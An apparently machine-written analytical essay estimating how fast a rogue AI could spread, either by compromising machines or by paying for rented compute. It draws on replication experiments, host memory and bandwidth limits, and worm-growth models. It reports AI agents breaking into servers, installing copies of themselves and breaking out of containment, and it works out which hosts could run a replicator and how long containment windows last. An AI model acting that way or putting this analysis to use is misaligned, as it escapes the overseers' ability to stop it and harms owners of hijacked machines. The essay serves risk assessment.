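# How fast a rogue AI could spread by taking over machines or by paying for compute

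## The two ways to add a copy, and the estimate to be made

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of its developer or any other responsible person, whatever its motive. Much of the public argument over rogue AI is about motive. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, for example, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects that the agents in the incidents of 2026 "did exactly what they were trained to do". That may be right, but an agent that follows its instructions exactly can still run where nobody can turn it off.

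Researchers have worried for some years that such a system might multiply. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles. METR, the evaluation organisation that grew out of their team, published a threat model of rogue replication in 2024. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the end state as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives the task it was deployed for. As of December 2026 there is no known public report of such a population, and no one has a good estimate of how likely one is. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is "not zero,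 but nor is it guaranteed". It is easier to estimate how fast a population would grow once it existed, and how long responders would then have.

### What a copy consists of

The core of a language model is a file of learned numbers, called its weights. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion of these numbers, or parameters, Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion, and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the Qwen files are about 18 and 54 gigabytes. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

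A weights file does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and runs it to produce output, which is called inference. A program called an inference server or runtime does this. The output is only text, so to have effects the model also needs a harness, ordinary software that executes the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and keeps notes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a replica as complete and functional only if the weights, the application code and the runtime environment have all been set up on another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same list. When it tested a chain in which each copy produced the next, each copy also had to pass on the original prompt, the written instruction that started the chain. All this software needs electricity, a network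 connection and a processor with enough memory, and somebody pays for those, whether or not they know it.

So a copy, for the purpose of counting growth, is a running instance that can act and can try to produce further copies.

Moving the file is the easy part of making one. It takes a routine command and however long the connection needs. With an open-weight model the file does not even have to come from the parent: in some of the runs by Air and colleagues the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face, the public repository of models, without any suggestion that it should. The trouble lies in what surrounds the transfer. In the same experiments Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another open-weight model, gained full administrator control of a deliberately weak server in 36% of 25 runs and never once got a working replica going there. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 58% of 48 runs and produced a working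 replica in 33%. (Both sets leave out runs in which the model refused.)

An older result supports this. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up on new hardware and staying there. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best models of the time did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set themselves up on it and keep access. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights because they are already public. This is a good reason to base the estimate on open-weight models.

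Even easy copying can be noticed, though. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, points out in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous.

### Compromise and payment

A rogue system can get the hardware for another copy in two ways.

A rogue AI can add a copy of itself by taking over somebody else's machine, which is called spread by compromise. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) gives an example. The experimenters released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into an isolated virtual network from a single attacking machine. A language model small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU) directed it. On each target, the worm had to identify the weakness, gain administrator rights, install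 what it needed and launch an independent replica. Single attempts often failed, but the worm still spread because every replica kept trying, including on targets that had resisted earlier attempts.

An agent can also grow by payment, which means earning money from online work, or taking it by fraud, and renting a server to run a second instance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how the agent opens a new instance through a cloud provider's ordinary interface, transfers its keys, policies and memory, and resumes work, treating any one server as disposable. The agent doesn't break into anyone's machine, and to the provider it looks like another customer. This kind of growth is limited by the agent's income, the price of hardware and the provider's willingness to rent, not by security holes.

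Stolen money counts as payment here, since it buys hardware at the same price as honest money. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not know what form replication would take, and they listed some possible cases. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, a model that "breaches datacenters at a high pace" and "a model that scams people for compute credits". The first two spread by compromise, at very different speeds, and the third by payment.

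### Breaking in, breaking out and lasting escape

An agent can break into a thousand machines while its model runs in one place. News reports tend to confuse machines broken into with copies of the model, and an estimate that does the same will count break-ins instead of copies.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, which is gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems, from breaking out of the confines that a developer has set. Both have happened. He calls full escape, in which the model comes to run on hardware outside its developer's control, "hypothetical but perhaps nearby", and says the same of AI systems infiltrating organisations as insiders. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face combined breaking out with breaking in, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents' weights kept running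 on OpenAI's own computers throughout. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models the same month and said that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of them, as quoted by Common Dreams. A developer can still shut a model down as long as it runs only on hardware the developer controls.

In two laboratory tests, the model that did the hacking or directed the spread was not the model that was copied. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it hacked the target while its own weights stayed with Anthropic, and it left behind a copy of a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In Anthropic's October experiment, GLM-5.2 directed a spread across eight emulated Android devices and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it was too large for the devices. As Tom's Hardware points out, this does not show a small model replicating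 without help. All eight devices were taken over and had a model running, but nothing in the test suggests that the spread would have continued with GLM-5.2 switched off.

Some agents can also copy their harness without the model. According to the essay *personality self replicators*, the files that define an agent like those built on OpenClaw (a framework for long-running assistants) may total about 50 kilobytes. If such an agent uses a commercial model over the internet, it can move to another machine very quickly. But it stops working when the company supplying the model closes the account, so it is a weaker kind of copy than one that carries its own weights.

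Lasting escape, then, requires a model to run on hardware that its developer does not control, where no outside party can stop it with a single decision. None of the incidents in this year's headlines meets that standard. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts them into agents that exploited their containment (OpenAI and Hugging Face), misconfigured tests (Anthropic and the evaluation firm Irregular), a problem of trust between the coding tool Cursor and its host machine, and a controlled study with decoy systems. Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman wrote in October that "We don’t yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*). The lack of reports is decent evidence against a large, noisy worm, but much weaker evidence against a rogue model running on a few dozen rented servers whose bills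 are paid.

### Why neither speed nor size is enough

Four quantities describe a growing population of copies. The generation time is the time from a copy's start to the start of the copy it produces. The doubling time is how long the number of copies takes to double. The ceiling is the number of copies at which growth by a given route stops for lack of machines, income or supply. The containment window is the time from detection until responders can no longer shrink the population.

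Generation time and doubling time are equal only if every copy produces exactly one more per generation and none is lost. In general, if each copy produces on average *b* new ones per generation and responders remove a share *d* of the existing ones, then

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln(1 + *b* − *d*).

With a generation time of 12 hours and no losses, *b* = 1 gives a doubling time of 12 hours, and *b* = 0.5 gives about 20 hours. At *b* = 0.5, growth stops if responders remove half the copies in each generation (*d* = 0.5). *Self-Sovereign Agent* states the same condition in terms of rates, saying that an agent's lineage persists when new instances appear faster than existing ones are removed.

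Suppose two invented populations each start from one copy. The fast one doubles every 12 hours and runs out of machines at about 1,000 copies. The slow one doubles every 20 days and can grow to about a million. Responders notice either one when it reaches 64 copies, and can then remove at most 256 copies every 12 hours. Machines they clean can be taken over again, and accounts they close can be reopened.

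| | Fast, low ceiling | Slow, high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 12 hours | 20 days |
| Ceiling | about 1,000 copies | about 1,000,000 copies |
| Time from one copy to the ceiling | 5 days | 400 days |
| Size at which growth matches removal | 256 copies | about 14,600 copies |
| Containment window after detection at 64 copies | 1 day | about 157 days |

Responders have one day to act against the fast population and five months for the slow one, but if they miss the deadline, they face a thousand copies in the fast case and a million in the slow case. Small changes in the assumptions can alter these results a good deal. If the fast population could never exceed 200 copies, it would not outgrow the clean-up crew's capacity, and responders would have no deadline. If nobody noticed the slow population until it reached 15,000 copies, responders would already be too late, however slowly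 it had grown. The second case is somewhat worrying because paying customers attract less attention than intruders.

A count of copies can also mislead because copies differ enormously in how much work they do. Anthropic ran one mid-sized model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 cheap Android TV boxes and got 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or some 34,000 a day. It then considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, that fleet would hold about 133,000 copies. Tom's Hardware reports that their combined output would equal roughly 40 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU). Forty such GPUs fit in five ordinary servers. This estimate is generous because the boxes in the test shared a local network, and boxes scattered across the world would be slower.

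Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He has a strong case on computing power. But the fleet is harder to shut down than five servers in a rack, because it has two million plugs instead of one. Anthropic, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, describes a replicator that is slow, "with a doubling time of days", and hard to shut down because it has no central point. An estimate therefore has to include both the number of copies and their computing capacity.

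### The steps of the estimate

The order matters, because each step uses the results of those before it.

1. **Find which machines can run the model.** The inputs are the size of the weights, the memory and speed of different kinds of hardware, and how many of each kind exist. On the compromise route only usable hosts count: machines that the system can reach, break into and run the model on at a useful speed.
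2. **Work out how fast each route grows.** For compromise this needs the time and the success rate of each stage in the cycle. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the five that Anthropic uses: find a target, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the weights and software, start inference, and repeat from there. For payment it needs a copy's income after expenses, the price of hardware and the delay in obtaining it. Both need the rate at which copies disappear.
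3. **Find where each route stops.** Compromise runs out of usable hosts. Payment runs out of income, or of hardware that anyone will rent or sell. The inputs are the number of hosts that remain vulnerable, the size of the markets or frauds that supply the money, and the spare supply of suitable machines.
4. **Decide which route sets the pace.** This takes the growth rates and ceilings from the previous steps, plus the number of copies and the money at the start. The answer can change along the way, when a fast route fills up and a slow one carries on, and it can differ between models. GLM-5.2 completed Anthropic's replication test but needs hardware that few people own. Qwen3.5-9B fits on far more machines and could not complete the test unaided.
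5. **Turn the growth rate into time.** The inputs are how large the population is when somebody notices it, how long responders take to act, how many copies they can remove per day, and how many of the removed copies come back.

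## Which machines can run a capable model

A machine can host a copy only if it has enough memory for the model and can read that memory fast enough to get work done. Both limits are simple to calculate, and together they rule out most connected devices for most models.

### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in working memory while it runs them, either in its main memory or in the faster memory on a graphics card. The weights take up

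memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users often round these weights to 4 bits each (quantisation), which cuts the memory needed to a quarter, usually with a small loss of quality. Qwen3.5-9B shrinks from 18 GB to 4.5 GB, Qwen3.6-27B from 54 GB to 13.5 GB, and GLM-5.2 from about 1,490 GB to 372 GB.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) loaded a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at 4 bits. His file took 768 MB, compared with 500 MB by the formula. Quantisation tools tend to leave some parts of a model at higher precision, and those parts make up a large share of a very small model. Files for the three models here are more likely to be a tenth or a fifth larger than the formula suggests.

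A running model also needs room for its working notes, so to speak. For each token it has read or written, it stores intermediate results that it will need again. In a standard design these take

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that GLM-5.2 installed in Anthropic's replication test, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. A short chat of 2,000 tokens needs a quarter of a gigabyte, which hardly matters. A history of 32,000 tokens needs 4.2 GB, more than the model's own weights at 4 bits. Agents build up long histories, because the harness keeps feeding the output of their commands back to them. Some newer designs store much less, and a harness can trim old material, but an estimate should still allow a few gigabytes on top of the weights.

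### How fast it can run

To produce one token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that the token uses. It does little arithmetic with each weight, so on most machines the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

A desktop PC can read its main memory at around 80 GB per second. Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits can therefore produce at most about 6 tokens per second on it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, reads about 1,000 GB per second, and an H100 reads about 3,350.

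GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), an anonymous news digest, puts the number in use at about 40 billion out of 753 billion, slightly above the usual total of 744 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the processor reads about 20 GB per token instead of 372 GB, which saves time. All 372 GB still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

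| At 4 bits | Weights in memory | Read per token | Limit on a desktop PC, no GPU | Limit on an RTX 4090 | Limit on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 18 tokens/s | 220 tokens/s | 740 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 6 tokens/s | 74 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | about 20 GB | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

Actual speeds are lower, sometimes by half. The limits also apply to a machine serving one agent. A server that handles many requests together reads each weight once for all of them, so an H100 running Qwen3.5-9B could serve dozens of agents at useful speeds. Each of those agents is a copy, but they all stop running if someone unplugs the server.

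Reading input, by contrast, is limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic, because it can take in many tokens in one pass over the weights. An agent setting up software reads a lot of error logs. A GPU can get through a long one almost at once, but a cheap processor may need many minutes.

### The machines that exist

In Valve's Steam Hardware Survey, a monthly sample of gamers' PCs, 8 GB was the most common amount of graphics memory throughout 2025. Only a few percent of the machines had cards with 24 GB or more. Most of the PCs surveyed had 16 or 32 GB of main memory. Gamers buy better graphics cards than other people, so the average home or office PC is weaker.

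Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits fits on the typical gaming card, with about 3 GB left for its context. Qwen3.6-27B is too large for that card, but it fits on a 16 GB card with very little memory to spare and comfortably on a 24 GB one. A PC with 32 GB of main memory can also run it without a graphics card, at about 5 tokens per second. According to the newsletter *Newsroom Test*, Google's Gemma 4 12B runs on any laptop with 16 GB of memory, even without a GPU, and is as capable as the 26-billion-parameter version. If that holds outside benchmarks, a common laptop can now run a model as capable as one that recently needed a good gaming PC.

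Almost no home computer can hold GLM-5.2. The 4-bit weights alone take up most of the memory of five H100s, which have 80 GB each, and in practice an operator would use a standard server with eight. The 16-bit version needs three such servers. A server with 512 GB of main memory and no GPU could also hold the 4-bit version and might generate 10 or 20 tokens per second, so GLM-5.2 could run on some servers bought for purposes other than AI.

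There are millions of data-centre GPUs worldwide. Each copy of GLM-5.2 needs eight H100s, so a million H100s could hold at most 125,000 copies, and only if all the GPUs were free. Most are already in use. A few cloud companies and AI developers own most of them and fill their memory with their own models. To run there, a rogue model would have to displace work that somebody is paying for, and the customer would probably complain within the hour. An idle gaming PC is much less powerful, but a rogue model running on one is less likely to be noticed.

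The experiments in which a model copied itself onto real GPUs are consistent with this. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a data-centre card one generation older than the H100. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the Toronto worm also ran its model on the GPUs of the computers it had compromised. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether a model could run without GPUs.

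### Anthropic's test of cheap hardware

Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The paper combines several separate experiments, and much of the confusion in the press comes from treating them as a single experiment.

The 15 off-brand TV boxes in the hardware experiment cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. Together they ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model that has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them per token. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a small piece of it, a method called sharding (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Nolan and Tom's Hardware say each box had 4 GB of memory, which Tom's Hardware considers a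 luxury for this kind of product. Centrum.cz gives a range of 1 to 4 GB. The difference affects any extrapolation, because each copy of the model would need several times as many boxes if they had only 1 GB each.

The boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, or one every 2.6 seconds, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. Memory bandwidth probably explains only part of the delay, because each token requires reading about 2 GB at 4-bit precision, and even cheap memory delivers several gigabytes per second. Slow processors and traffic between the boxes probably account for the rest.

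That traffic would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. Suppose the boxes are in different homes, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between any two. If each token passes once along a chain of 15 boxes, the delays add about 0.75 seconds to the 2.6 seconds per token. If the boxes exchange results twice in every layer of a 30-layer model, the delays add 3 seconds and roughly halve the speed.

A sharded copy is also fragile. If each machine is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. At 99% each, that rises to 86%. Spare machines could hold the same pieces, but then each copy would take up more of the fleet.

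### Setting up on unfamiliar machines

In another experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware it had not been prepared for. According to Tom's Hardware, the nine included Nvidia's small Jetson Nano boards, Apple Silicon Macs, Xeon servers, a Google TPU (Google's own AI chip), AMD's MI300X and a PC with an RTX 4090. This result is the most relevant to counting potential hosts, because an ordinary worm needs a separate version for each kind of processor, so a model that can work out the installation for itself has a wider range of targets.

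Michael Bailey, who studies worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, points out in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the Mirai botnet of 2016 already ran on routers and cameras with different processors. People had to do some work for each new type of processor, at least recompiling the program. Bailey says automating that work would be new, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

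The eight-out-of-nine figure counts hardware types and doesn't measure how often an attempt works. In another experiment, instances of the same model left notes for their successors. The first generation succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time. Centrum.cz reports rates between 61% and 84% for later generations, and Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives the 84% rate for the fifth. Only the notes, which take up a few kilobytes, changed between generations, while the model's weights stayed the same.

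Anthropic estimates that setting up inference on TV-box hardware would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. It calculated these times from the number of tokens the setup task required and the speed it had measured on the boxes. At 0.39 tokens per second, 71 to 150 hours corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

A copy that needs 100,000 tokens to set up the next one must produce about 1.2 tokens per second to finish within a day. The TV boxes run at a third of that speed. A desktop PC without a GPU could run Qwen3.5-9B well above it. A gaming card producing 50 tokens per second would get through 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 33 to 70 minutes, about a hundred times faster than the boxes. The choice of host therefore affects growth through both the number of copies there can be and the time each takes to produce the next.

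Failed attempts lengthen the cycle. If a failure takes as long as a success, the expected time per working setup is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. For Qwen3.5-9B, this gives 62 to 113 hours at a 45% success rate and 33 to 61 hours at 84%, so the notes would cut the time almost in half. Both ranges leave out the time needed to find a target and break in, but they agree with Zhou and Freeman's description of "a doubling time of days". Digital Trends' figure of roughly a day per doubling is too short.

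Tom's Hardware calculates, more sceptically, that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years. That figure is correct as a total amount of work, but the copies work at the same time. A population that doubled every 28 hours would pass two million after 21 doublings, in less than 25 days. This estimate is far too short, because it assumes that no attempt fails, that every copy finds a new host immediately and that one device can hold a whole model. Even so, a slow setup does not by itself rule out a large population.

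### The replication test

Most of the headlines came from the test in which GLM-5.2 spread across eight emulated Android devices, which were Google Cloud machines. The researchers started an agent on one of them and told it to spread to the others. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The researchers gave the small models a way to ask a larger one for help, but the small models made no meaningful use of it, according to Tom's Hardware. They could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes in combining them.

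The test machines accepted commands through Android's debugging interface without asking for a password. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this makes the results an upper bound. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* calls it a best-case scenario for the worm. Centrum.cz, citing research on the Kimwolf botnet, reports that some cheap boxes leave the factory with this interface open. Standard Android keeps it off until the owner turns it on and approves the connection. So the test machines resembled a real but unusually insecure class of product.

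Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux, objected more sharply. In a post that Nolan quotes, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still had not shown what its title claims. He complained that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that access to the targets was open. The orders matter least for an estimate of speed, because a criminal could give the same ones. The launching software matters more, because on a real device something has to start the model and restart it after the owner unplugs the device. The open access matters most, since it removed the step at which most attempts on properly configured machines would presumably fail.

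Bailey also objects to the term "self-replicating", partly because a model sharded across 15 machines is not complete on any of them, whereas a conventional worm puts a full copy of itself on every machine it infects.

The larger gap is that no single experiment covered the whole cycle. The TV boxes ran a model that did not spread. Qwen3.5-9B installed inference servers but did not break into any machines. GLM-5.2 spread across emulated devices that were too small to hold it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the study did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where GLM-5.2 would have to run. Anthropic's team has shown that most of the parts exist. Whether they work together on hostile hardware is an open question, and there is good reason to doubt it for now because the competent model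 is too large for the available machines.

### Will small models close the gap by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of the year if they keep improving at their historical rate. They write, "Small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after." They measured the rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

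A rough independent check gives a similar date. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the index, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one high-end gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, and the digest that described its architecture placed it between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on a test of office work. If the lag has stayed the same, a model that fits on a gaming card should match GLM-5.2 between December 2026 and June 2027, or a little earlier, because GLM-5.2 was itself somewhat behind the frontier. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, though he allowed that Anthropic's staff may know things he doesn't. His date is at the late end of the estimated range, and Anthropic's is at the early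 end.

But a model that matches another's score on a general index may not match its result in the replication test. Replication requires completing several steps in a row, so small weaknesses compound. A model that completes each of five steps 90% of the time completes all five in 59% of attempts, but at 70% per step this falls to 17%. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than on long, untidy tasks, in which case the index overstates their ability.

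However, when Air and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B hack a server and install a working replica of itself, it succeeded in a third of its runs. Their test was easier than Anthropic's in some respects, because the server had a planted weakness and the model had an A100 to run on. But the model also had to find and exploit a flaw, while Anthropic's agents could get in without one. A model under 30 billion parameters can already replicate itself under some laboratory conditions, and it would not be surprising if another one passed Anthropic's eight-machine test within months.

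A fair check of the forecast in January 2027 would repeat that test with the best open-weight model under 30 billion parameters and no larger model directing it. A stricter check would also require the model to run on the machines it takes over.

Even a pass would not solve the memory problem. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 GB at 4 bits however capable it is, and the TV boxes already in people's homes will not gain memory by December. If the forecast is correct, gaming PCs and better laptops would become plausible hosts for an unaided replicator on that date. A 4 GB box would not, except as one of many that each hold a piece of the model.

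### Infected devices and usable hosts

Take a botnet of two million TV boxes, roughly Kimwolf at its peak, and suppose that each box can spare 2 GB for a share of the weights. Ignoring histories and spares, the fleet holds:

| Model at 4 bits | Boxes per copy | Copies at most |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | about 667,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7 | about 286,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 186 | about 10,750 |

These figures are not forecasts, and the real numbers might be half as large, because Anthropic used 15 boxes for a model slightly smaller than Qwen3.6-27B. Requiring a useful speed lowers them further. Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while Gemma4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion. If the boxes slow down in proportion, Qwen3.6-27B would produce about 0.06 tokens per second, and a setup of 100,000 tokens would take 20 days. For GLM-5.2, if each box is online 99% of the time,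 all 186 are online together about 15% of the time. By any sensible standard of speed, two million infected boxes would provide no usable hosts for GLM-5.2 and hardly any for Qwen3.6-27B.

Anthropic estimated that such a fleet would have the computing power of at most 40 H100s. The fleet's 133,000 copies would together produce 52,000 tokens per second, so the estimate works out to about 1,300 tokens per second per H100. An H100 serving many requests at once could well produce more than that with a model that uses so few parameters per token, in which case the fleet would be equivalent to fewer than 40 H100s.

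Counting every infected device as a host therefore greatly overstates the number of hosts, by an amount that depends on the model. A hypothetical botnet of a million devices might contain 900,000 routers, cameras and TV boxes, 90,000 ordinary PCs with 16 GB of memory, and 10,000 PCs with a 24 GB graphics card. Qwen3.5-9B could run whole on all 100,000 PCs, Qwen3.6-27B on only the 10,000 with the graphics card, and GLM-5.2 on none of the devices.

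The devices that are easiest to break into tend to have the least memory, so multiplying the share of devices that an attacker can break into (say 10%) by the share that can run the model (say 10%) would usually overestimate how many meet both conditions. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, consider home and small-business devices likely first targets because these are online and have had "minimal security measures". Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that phones and computers have teams of engineers who design and patch them, while the makers of cheap connected devices often provide no way to fix a flaw. The link between weak security and low memory may not last. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing kits with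 built-in chips for running small models, which could be more powerful but still poorly secured.

A machine also needs a copy of the model's weights. Sending the 4-bit file over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second takes half an hour for Qwen3.5-9B, an hour and a half for Qwen3.6-27B, and more than 41 hours for GLM-5.2. Downloading it from a public repository is usually faster. A TV box also needs enough storage for the file.

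An infected device that cannot run the model can still help a rogue system by scanning for targets, relaying traffic or storing pieces of the weights. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine spreading and uses a model only when it encounters something unfamiliar. A few thousand capable machines could then direct a very large number of weak ones. The infected devices could multiply as fast as a conventional worm while the number of copies of the model barely grew.

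## How fast self-spreading programs take over machines

Worms have spread by taking over machines since 1988. Researchers recorded some outbreaks almost minute by minute, and one short equation fits the early stages of the best-recorded ones well. The equation also applies to a rogue AI, but the speeds of past worms mostly don't, because those programs were tiny.

### The growth equation

The standard model of a worm is

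d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*).

*I* is the number of infected hosts, and d*I*/d*t* is the number of new infections per hour (or per second, for a very fast worm). The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds and takes over per hour at the start, when almost all are uninfected. *N* is the number of hosts that the worm can infect. For a rogue AI that has to run its model on every machine it takes, *N* is the number of usable hosts. The factor 1 − *I*/*N* is the share of those hosts not yet infected.

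A worm with β = 1 per hour and *N* = 100,000 adds about 100 new hosts per hour when it has infected 100, because nearly every vulnerable machine it finds is still uninfected. The rate peaks at 25,000 per hour, when 50,000 hosts are infected. At 99,000 infected hosts it has fallen to 990 per hour, because 99 out of every 100 vulnerable machines the worm finds already have it.

While *I* is small compared with *N*, the last factor is close to 1 and the growth is exponential, with

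doubling time = ln 2 / β ≈ 0.69 / β.

The full solution is an S-shaped (logistic) curve,

*I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + e^(−β(*t* − *T*))),

where *T* is the moment at which half the vulnerable hosts have the worm. Most of the time passes before anything looks dramatic. In the example, the worm needs about 9 hours to get from one host to 10,000, and then 4.4 hours to get from 10,000 to 90,000.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derived the equation to explain how the Code Red worm spread. It assumed that *N* stays fixed, that every infected machine searches for targets at the same rate and picks them at random, and that nobody cleans an infected machine. These assumptions aren't quite true, but the equation works well as long as the worm spreads faster than people respond to it.

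Cleaning infected machines can limit a slower worm. If owners clean a share δ of the infected hosts per hour and the cleaned machines remain vulnerable, the early growth rate falls from β to β − δ, and the number of infected hosts levels off at *N*(1 − δ/β) instead of *N*. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, the worm infects at most half of the vulnerable hosts at any one time.

### Four outbreaks

| | Early doubling time | Peak size | What limited it |
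|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 23 to 26 minutes | 359,000 | A built-in stop, when few vulnerable servers were left |
| Slammer (2003) | 6 to 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 | Network capacity, then vulnerable servers |
| Mirai (2016) | 76 minutes | 600,000 | Devices with factory-set passwords |
| Kimwolf (2025–26) | about 4 days (a rough estimate) | over 2 million | Access to devices inside home networks |

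Code Red infected Microsoft web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about three weeks earlier. Because of a bug, every copy of the first version worked through the same lists of addresses. New copies mostly tried machines that older ones had already tried, so the worm spread linearly rather than exponentially. A corrected version appeared on 19 July 2001 and infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and Brown.

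Staniford and his co-authors fitted β = 1.8 per hour to one set of measurements, and Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted 1.6 to another, which gives doubling times of 23 and 26 minutes. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) notes that growth was already slowing by then but would have continued without the cutoff.

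Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, about six months after the patch came out. The program was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet, so an infected machine could send it to one address after another without waiting for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply or a timeout, so it tried only about 11 addresses per second from each host, while Slammer averaged about 4,000. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each infected host initially took over about seven others per minute, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

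At that initial rate, the equation predicts 90% infection in about two minutes. Slammer took longer because its own traffic, over 55 million packets per second after three minutes, clogged the networks it was spreading through. Lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, attribute the departure from the curve to a fall in β when the internet ran out of carrying capacity. Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

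The published doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red are probably a little too long. Both equal 1/β, which is the time one host takes to infect another. New hosts start infecting others during that time, so by the equation the infected population doubles sooner, in about 6 seconds for Slammer and 26 minutes for Code Red.

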